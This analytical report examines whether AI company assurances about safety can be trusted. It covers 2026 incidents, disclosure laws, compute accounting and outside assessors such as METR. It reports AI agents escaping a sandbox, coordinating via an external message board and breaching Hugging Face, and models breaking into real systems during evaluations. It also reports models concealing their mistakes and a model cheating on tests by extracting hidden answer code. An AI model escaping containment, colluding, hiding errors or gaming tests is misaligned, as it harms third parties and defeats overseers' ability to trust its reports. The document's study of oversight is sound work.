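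Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire Altman, and he lost his influence after Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI never put its promise into practice; otherwise, it may have tried for a few months and then given up.

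Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That change of priorities might be a good one, but they did not say what had happened to the 20%.

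### Agents and contractors in 2026

Intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which it had been testing in a cyber evaluation. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) reports that the agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed testing environment, and had worked together through an external message board. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

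For a week after the attack ended, an OpenAI representative could have said in good faith that the company had nothing to do with it. If 700 employees had attacked another company, one of them would very likely have told a manager. Agents may not report such a thing, in which case the company would learn of it only by reading their logs. Asking the agents is not a reliable substitute. Shinde reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour, which included models concealing their mistakes. A safety lead who relies on an agent's summary of its own work might therefore certify an account that is wrong or that hides something.

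OpenAI explained the incident partly by saying that the security around its models had to improve as the models became more capable. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning in August and tightened its rules for restarting jobs.

OpenAI took much longer to find another incident, which involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. One reason for such delays may be the petabytes of unread logs that Altman mentioned in September. A register of jobs like Control Room would narrow down where to look, but somebody would still have to find out what the agents did during each job.

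According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as early as April. It is unclear how much of the three months or more before the disclosure the company spent unaware of the breaches and how much it spent investigating them. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

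Outside testers can also delay a company's learning of an incident. UK AISI began the evaluation involving GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's model and the rest models from another laboratory. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after noticing the activity, and OpenAI published an account the next day.

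UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's cyber work, to measure what the model could do. The instructions specified which systems the agents could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. If OpenAI had told an official that the test of its model was contained, both OpenAI and UK AISI might have believed it, even though the agents' instructions left part of the boundary undefined.

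Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI companies, meant to run its evaluations without internet access. It told OpenAI's models that they had none, but a configuration mistake let them online. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. It has paused the evaluations, added safeguards and begun writing a paper on how to contain such tests. The affected third parties have been notified.

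Incidents during Irregular's tests also involved Meta and Google. When several companies hire the same tester, one mistake in its set-up can make all their assurances false. If three developers had told an official that their cyber tests were isolated, the official would have had fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. But a shared tester that finds a fault can warn all its clients.

In response, OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers, including how to identify riskier evaluations, agree on their scope, assess requests for internet access and decide when to stop a test. It also promised a clearer process for reporting incidents, which would help its representatives most if it came with a deadline.

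### How long it took companies to find out

The table gives the dates for the 2026 cases. "Unknown" means that the date or person is not established.

| Case | Date of the event | Who noticed first | When the company knew | When it told others | Whose systems were involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Three outside organisations |
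| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | August, exact day unknown | 10 September | The Australian government |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | Apparently Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | 20 July | By 4 August, exact day unknown | Hugging Face |
| UK AISI's evaluation (OpenAI) | Evaluation began 25 July | UK AISI, 28 July | 3 August | 4 August | UK AISI's test range and outside internet services |
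| Irregular's evaluation (OpenAI) | Unknown | Apparently Irregular, date unknown | 29 July | 4 August | Irregular's test environment and an outside website |
| Irregular's evaluations (Meta and Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Irregular's test environment, others unknown |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's representatives could have given false assurances in good faith for 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August the company found out. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A penalty for false statements could have affected only those later days, when someone at the company knew there was something to disclose.

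Suppose that on 31 July, OpenAI's head of safety had signed a list of every incident since 1 June in which the company's models had acted on outside systems without permission. She could have included the incidents involving Hugging Face and the website in Irregular's test. She would have missed the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had not yet discovered, and the UK AISI incident, which UK AISI had noticed three days earlier but not yet reported. Her list would have been correct but at most half complete. By 11 September, she could have listed all four incidents.

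So a certification about an earlier period is more reliable than one about a recent period. An official who needs a current answer could accept an early certification and require the company to correct it as new facts emerge. Contracts can also shorten some of the delays. If a contract had required testers to report a suspected incident within a day, OpenAI would have heard from UK AISI by 29 July. Such a rule would not have helped in the Medicare case unless an outside tester was involved.

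### Incidents that nobody has found

These cases show that a company can be unaware of what happens on its own systems or a contractor's, but not how often companies' assurances are wrong. Measuring that would require counting all the assurances companies gave, including the true ones, which don't make the news, and all the false ones, including those nobody has caught. Google kept Dragonfly secret for more than 18 months before The Intercept exposed it, and a similar project with more loyal staff might have stayed secret.

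The delays in the table probably understate how long companies take to find incidents, because the table can include only incidents that someone has found. Suppose a company's agents cause two incidents a week, one of which is found after 2 weeks and the other after 20. At the end of week 13, the company knows about 11 of the 26 incidents, and every one of them took 2 weeks to find. It might conclude that it finds its incidents within a fortnight, when the true average is 11 weeks. Researchers studying the summer of 2026 in the autumn of that year have the same problem. The table also covers only a small part of what OpenAI has found, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late October.

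The number of rows per company is also a poor basis for ranking them. OpenAI has the most partly because it published dates and searched its logs. A company that never searched would have a clean record, and its head of safety could sign almost any assurance in good faith.

A method that ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose outsiders have reported 10 incidents to a company. The company then searches its logs without using those reports and finds 40 incidents, including 8 of the 10. The search seems to catch about 80% of incidents, so the true total is probably around 50. The company knows about 42 of them (its own 40 and the 2 that only outsiders found), which leaves about 8 undiscovered.

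The estimate depends on outsiders and the log search finding incidents independently. But both are likely to find the most obvious incidents, such as an attack by hundreds of agents, and to miss the same less obvious ones. The 80% would then be too high, and there would be more than 8 undiscovered incidents. An official could still ask a company to run this exercise before its safety lead signs, and to report how many incidents already known to outsiders its search had missed.

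## What company reports disclose and what laws require them to state

An official can read a company's existing disclosures before asking anyone for a signature. Large AI developers publish safety policies and summaries of their tests, answer questionnaires from outside groups and send reports to regulators. Laws in some places now penalise certain false statements. The companies' documents tend to be fairly clear about models that are about to be released, but much vaguer about which teams, affiliates and data centres they cover.

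### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to write one, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on each criterion would score 54%.

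An official might ask a representative to certify that the company follows its framework, but this would give little assurance if the framework contains few firm commitments. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could comply by briefly considering a pause and then continuing. It is also hard to tell who would be in a position to sign. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

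The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with careful staff but a vague framework would get a worse score than it deserved. G42's third place needs extra caution because SaferAI, the research group behind the study, helped write G42's framework. The study's four dimensions are risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and none of them measures which subsidiaries, partners or rented clusters a framework applies to.

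Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A representative could have truthfully certified both before and after such a change that the company was following its framework.

### What companies say about internal deployment

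Companies publish most of their documents about a model when they release it, so these documents don't cover models that only their own staff use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will appear first inside the companies that develop them, and says that some may only ever be used there. Reports in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic have models they may never release are consistent with this prediction.

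In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, emailed 35 questions to nine AI companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Three of the questions were about broad internal deployment, which FLI defines as many teams within the company having access to a model for normal use.

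OpenAI answered that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment, when many of its staff were already using the model. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release under its own framework. These answers are easier to believe because they don't flatter the company.

When asked what testing it required before broad internal use, OpenAI described a monitoring system that runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". An official would want to know what counts as standard, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cyber evaluation, which may well not count. OpenAI's view of the risk had also changed. In July 2025, and again late that year, it told the Future of Life Institute that it would need extra safeguards during development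 for models at its "Critical" level of capability, and that it had no such models. By 2026 it was saying that internal use becomes a concern in its own right once a model reaches the lower "High" level in cybersecurity.

xAI said in July 2025 that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment at all. It did not reply in 2026. By Grossman's reasoning, an official should suspect that its answer had not improved, although a company can have duller reasons for ignoring a questionnaire.

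FLI writes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its survey therefore records what companies are willing to say in writing, and any of it could be wrong. Some answers are riskier to get wrong than others. For example, Google DeepMind told FLI that it had fully implemented every policy, process and safeguard its framework required, and California law forbids large developers to make false statements about implementing their frameworks.

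FLI also gave the survey answers and other evidence to a panel of seven experts, who graded the nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the indicators covers affiliates or externally hosted compute. The internal-deployment questions cover other teams' use of a model but not what those teams might be training.

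The index includes an example of a representative vouching for something he could not see for himself. When pressed about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike during the campaign against Iran, Dario Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He still maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. To give that assurance soundly, he needed to know only that a human had made the decision, but he would have had to learn this from the military.

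Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to covering hosts, since its first edition, in 2023, gave companies credit for disclosing who owned the hardware used to build their main models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. The index does not verify that disclosures are true, and it covers only one flagship model per company, so it would not reveal a second team's training run.

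### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of its wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

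The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Its duties are stricter for the most powerful models, which are presumed to include any trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
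|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose activity counts? | The legal person that trains the model. Affiliates count only towards a revenue test | The same, but a "person" can be a group acting in concert | The developer. The definition of an affiliate matches California's | Whoever develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and markets it under its own name |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, in the framework and in confidential summaries | Yes, in the same two ways | Yes, in the framework | Mostly only for models that the company markets or plans to market |
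| Who signs? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though the company names three contacts for inquiries | An independent auditor reports each year from 2028 | People with legal authority to represent the company answer formal requests |
| What does a false statement cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act, then up to $3 million | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
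| Is good-faith ignorance a defence? | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | The auditor checks compliance whatever the company believed | Against a fine, yes, unless the company was negligent |

SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates matter only for this revenue test. If Waymo trained a model above the law's computing threshold, it would count as a large developer because of the revenue of Alphabet's other companies, and would have to publish its own framework. But Google would not have to mention Waymo's model in its documents, and a Google representative who said "we comply with SB 53" would be speaking only for Google. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois's SB 315, defines affiliates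 in the same words.

New York requires companies to disclose a little more about themselves. A large developer must file a statement every two years that lists its business names and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must update the statement after any material change, and the state can penalise false information in it separately. An official could use the filing to work out which companies a representative's "we" might include, though it doesn't list subsidiaries' training runs or rented clusters. The law applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

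### How the laws treat internal use

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. In most of them, they found, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, so a court might be able to extend existing rules to internal use. The California Legislature ruled out that reading a few months later in SB 53, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it keeps internal. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either, so tests like those by UK AISI and Irregular don't require a report.

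SB 53 separately requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. The office can compare these summaries with what the company's representatives say elsewhere, but the public can't, because the summaries are confidential.

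A company can choose a different reasonable reporting schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The duty applies only to existing assessments, so a company that never assessed a particular model would have nothing to summarise. It might then be breaking its own framework, however, which is itself a violation.

The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the market. The Act's introductory text excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Under the code, a company that plans to sell a model should also assess its risks during development.

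Both state laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so neither deadline starts while the company is unaware of the incident. OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare incident would probably not have broken either rule, because an incident usually has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe to qualify. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A representative might therefore have been able to certify truthfully that the company had no critical safety incidents in the summer of 2026, which would have surprised a listener who had read about Hugging Face.

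### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large developer from making such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. The word "misleading" is useful because it can cover statements that are literally true, like Pichai's description of Dragonfly as an "experiment".

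The rule is narrower than an official might hope. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. "No other team is training a larger model" is a claim about computing power, so a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover it. That argument would be weaker if the company had made the claim while explaining how it controls risk. OpenAI announced its September pause after an agent got around its restrictions, so the case for applying the rule to a false claim about that pause would be stronger.

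The rule exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone is not enough. This is close to the reasonable-enquiries rule described earlier. If a safety lead sincerely vouched for every cluster without asking about the rented ones, the state could still argue that a reasonable person would have asked. SB 53 doesn't specify how much a company must check, so the courts will probably have to decide.

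SB 53 also does not say whose good faith counts. The duty falls on the company, but people speak for it. A spokesman might sincerely deny a project because the managers running it lied to him, and it may have been reasonable for him to trust them. If a court considered only the spokesman's good faith, a company could protect itself by choosing representatives who know very little. If the court counted what anyone in the company knew, the company would have a strong reason to make sure its representatives could find out the truth.

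The fine also falls on the company. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the revenue threshold is $500 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%, though several false statements might count as several violations. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. California's SB 53 also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

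According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. The exemption probably makes it easier for an honest representative to speak, but combined with the smaller fine, it does little to deter a company from being careless.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that companies will stop talking about catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing can't make a false statement. This seems plausible for interviews and blog posts. But a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments in its published framework and transparency reports, which limits how much it can leave unsaid. A company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it generally has to explain what kind of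 material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether it used the redactions to hide a false statement.

The EU's law is stricter about completeness. When the European Commission formally requests information about a model, the company is responsible for incomplete answers as well as incorrect or misleading ones. If the Commission asked for every training run above a certain size, it could in principle fine a company that negligently left one out, but it would first have to discover that the run exists.

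### Independent audits

The law firm Akerman argues that California and New York do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. An early version of another California bill, *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a state body to review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings. Legislators removed that body from the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the amended bill the following month.

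Illinois has now adopted the audit requirement in SB 315. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results of audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

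An auditor's report is better evidence than a company's own word because an outsider has checked. But the audit tests whether the company follows a framework it wrote itself. If the company promises in its framework to test "our models" and never mentions those of affiliates, an auditor could find full compliance without asking about them. An auditor would find it hardest to fail the companies with the vaguest frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study. An official reading a clean audit would need to read the framework too, and ask which clusters and legal entities the auditor examined.

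The U.S. House of Representatives is considering a national version, *The FRONTIER Act*, which provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". The bill would also count affiliates and look at a 36-month period when deciding whether a developer is large, which would make it harder to escape the rules after one poor year. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it together.

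### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a board committee, and to use an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

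Trump's case for self-policing is that the United States should not slow down. CBS News reported him saying a few days before the signing that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. Supporters can also make more specific arguments. Companies can change their controls within weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend an outdated law. One accord can cover the whole country, whereas state laws differ. A company might also be franker with an auditor whose findings can't lead to a fine. Voluntary action has worked to some extent, since the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks before any law required it.

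The same passage of SB 53 also states that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". Critics of the accord can point to the abandoned pause pledges too. A company that breaks the accord loses some reputation, and it may be able to limit even that loss by explaining that circumstances have changed. If it hires a weak auditor, nobody can make it choose another. On 9 September, less than three weeks before it signed, OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules.

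In the theory of costly signals, the accord is an example of "tying hands", with the president and the press as the audience. How much a company would suffer for breaking it depends on whether anyone notices, and so largely on whether the auditors' findings become public. The accord could also gain some legal force through the state laws. If a representative falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved the company's controls on catastrophic risk, California could seek a penalty, because the announcement would be a statement about how the company manages that risk.

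### Whose computing power counts

Applying a threshold like California's $10^{26}$ operations requires somebody to add up the computing used to develop a model. This differs from the compute accounting described earlier, which starts from a set of chips and determines what they were doing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that loose counting rules let a developer leave out much of the work, and proposes counting everything a project used.

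One gap in disclosure comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another, usually more powerful, "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That excluded the cost of training the model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The figure may have been accurate for what it covered, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as the cost of building such a model from scratch.

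Another gap comes from discarded runs. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving the abandoned versions out of the count. This has some merit, because a run that crashed halfway adds nothing to the final model's abilities, and counting it would make a clumsy developer look more dangerous than a skilful one. Casper and colleagues reply that trying several versions is part of how a developer gets a good one.

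SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. It doesn't mention teachers or abandoned versions. Suppose a company does the following work, measured in units of $10^{25}$ operations:

| Work | Amount | Counted on a literal reading of SB 53 | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | 9 | 0 | 9 |
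| Two abandoned versions of the new model | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training the version it keeps | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on that version | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 7 | 20 |

The new model falls below California's threshold of 10 units on SB 53's count but reaches twice that threshold on the other count. The teacher by itself is also just below the threshold, so a company that had trained nothing bigger would not be a frontier developer. The EU's threshold is only 1 unit, so it would treat both models as powerful enough for its stricter rules. It also counts computing that a developer uses to generate training data.

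The largest developers have other models above California's threshold, so for them the gap applies to individual models. A distilled model could be about as capable as its teacher and still need no transparency report. A representative could then truthfully certify that the company had published reports on all its frontier models, even if it had published none on the distilled model.

Splitting the work between legal entities creates another gap. If two affiliates each do 6 units of training on the same model, the model has used 12 units, which makes it a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" that has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and neither affiliate has. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover the pair. Casper and colleagues likewise treat several legal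 entities in a formal partnership as one developer. Informal cooperation, where the companies share people and plans but have no contract, remains an open question.

Casper and colleagues would exempt free, openly available resources from the count, since their history is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished base model, downloading it again and counting its training as zero. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work began. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, but would make developers justify each exemption because ordinary improvements are easy to present as safety work.

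Computing on rented chips counts under both approaches. SB 53 counts operations regardless of who owns the hardware, and Casper and colleagues include whatever a developer buys from others. They allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, if the developer explains them in an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also recommend separate thresholds for money and computing power, so that one count might reveal a mistake or fraud in the other. An auditor could check the item for rented computing against the data centre owner's invoices.

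## Trials of outside assessors working inside AI companies

An auditor can check a developer's computing costs against a data centre owner's invoices, but to check most of what a safety lead vouches for, someone has to examine the models and the training records. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly let outsiders do this, most often METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. At first METR tested models over the internet and relied on the company's written answers for much of the rest. By late 2026, six of its employees had laptops and office space at Anthropic.

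### Written answers from OpenAI

In August 2025, METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR based it partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", a set of written questions about the model. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed from the public version: the exact wording and some details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

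The wording still matters to METR's readers, who, unlike METR, didn't know how the items were phrased. Suppose one item asked whether OpenAI was aware of any sign that the model hid its abilities during tests. A company that had searched hard and found nothing could truthfully answer no, but so could a company that had never looked. Their answers would have to differ if the item asked what the company had done to look for such signs.

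METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot that used a broader questionnaire. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies could withdraw from the exercise, but they had no right to approve the public report that followed. Because METR was assessing whole companies, it could ask about models that nobody planned to release.

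When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from this questionnaire and gave METR remote access to the model and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR tried to measure the length of task that Sol could complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often on METR's set-up than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

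METR did not consider any of these figures robust, so its view of Sol's abilities depended more on what OpenAI had told it. The table shows how its main conclusions would fare if OpenAI's information were false.

| METR's conclusion | Main evidence | If OpenAI's information were false |
|---|---|---|
| Sol cheats unusually often in METR's tests | METR's own observations | The conclusion would stand |
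| Sol is not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research | Test scores from OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities | Only the trend would support it |
| OpenAI seems able to catch dangerous misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions | Incidents that OpenAI shared, its monitoring of internal use, and its policy of not training models on what they write in their chain of thought | The conclusion would fall |

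Even for the first conclusion, METR had to trust OpenAI to connect it to the right model, because METR reached the model over the internet.

OpenAI could also have given incomplete information without being dishonest. The Medicare incident happened eight days before METR published its report on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until August. If METR had asked in June for every incident involving any OpenAI model, OpenAI would have left that one out even if it had answered honestly.

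METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had reported unflattering incidents, because a company that notices these would probably notice worse ones. It could become more worried, it added, if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, since the model might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that an assessor needs deep access to internal systems to tell whether a model behaves better or is hiding its misbehavior, and that a test before release doesn't provide this access.

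OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A favourable report is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. By Milgrom's reasoning, readers should also wonder about any assessments that were never published.

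### From short visits to embedded teams

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 brought outsiders into OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first and eventually six. To read all 70,000 of the agents' messages and files in six days, each of the three would have had to get through almost 3,900 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

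On 12 September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026) quotes him in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* as saying that the evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

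In negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes questions for developers about whether training might be hiding worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

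Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports from outside the company. For the first review, METR (2025) used evidence such as Anthropic's test results, a pilot audit of its models' behaviour, and METR's earlier estimates of what Claude models could do. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

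CNA reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators:

- **Narrow investigations.** Evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Wider information.** Evaluators can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some material, and they can publicly challenge the redactions.
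- **Employee-like access.** The publication rights are similar to those for wider information. METR is the only evaluator at this level so far.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough, and Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying this work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

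In the table, "unknown" again means that the detail is not established.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people | Unknown |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Unknown, though Transluce plans further work in 2027 |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Code, training data, training records and saved versions of models, for agreed models, periods and questions | METR: samples from one training run. Transluce: models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models and systems |
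| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and anything OpenAI withholds over security, intellectual property or technical difficulty | METR: all other runs, in the first phase. Transluce: anything OpenAI has not approved. Goodfire: unknown |
| Publication | METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions in two reports | The assessors can publish findings. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
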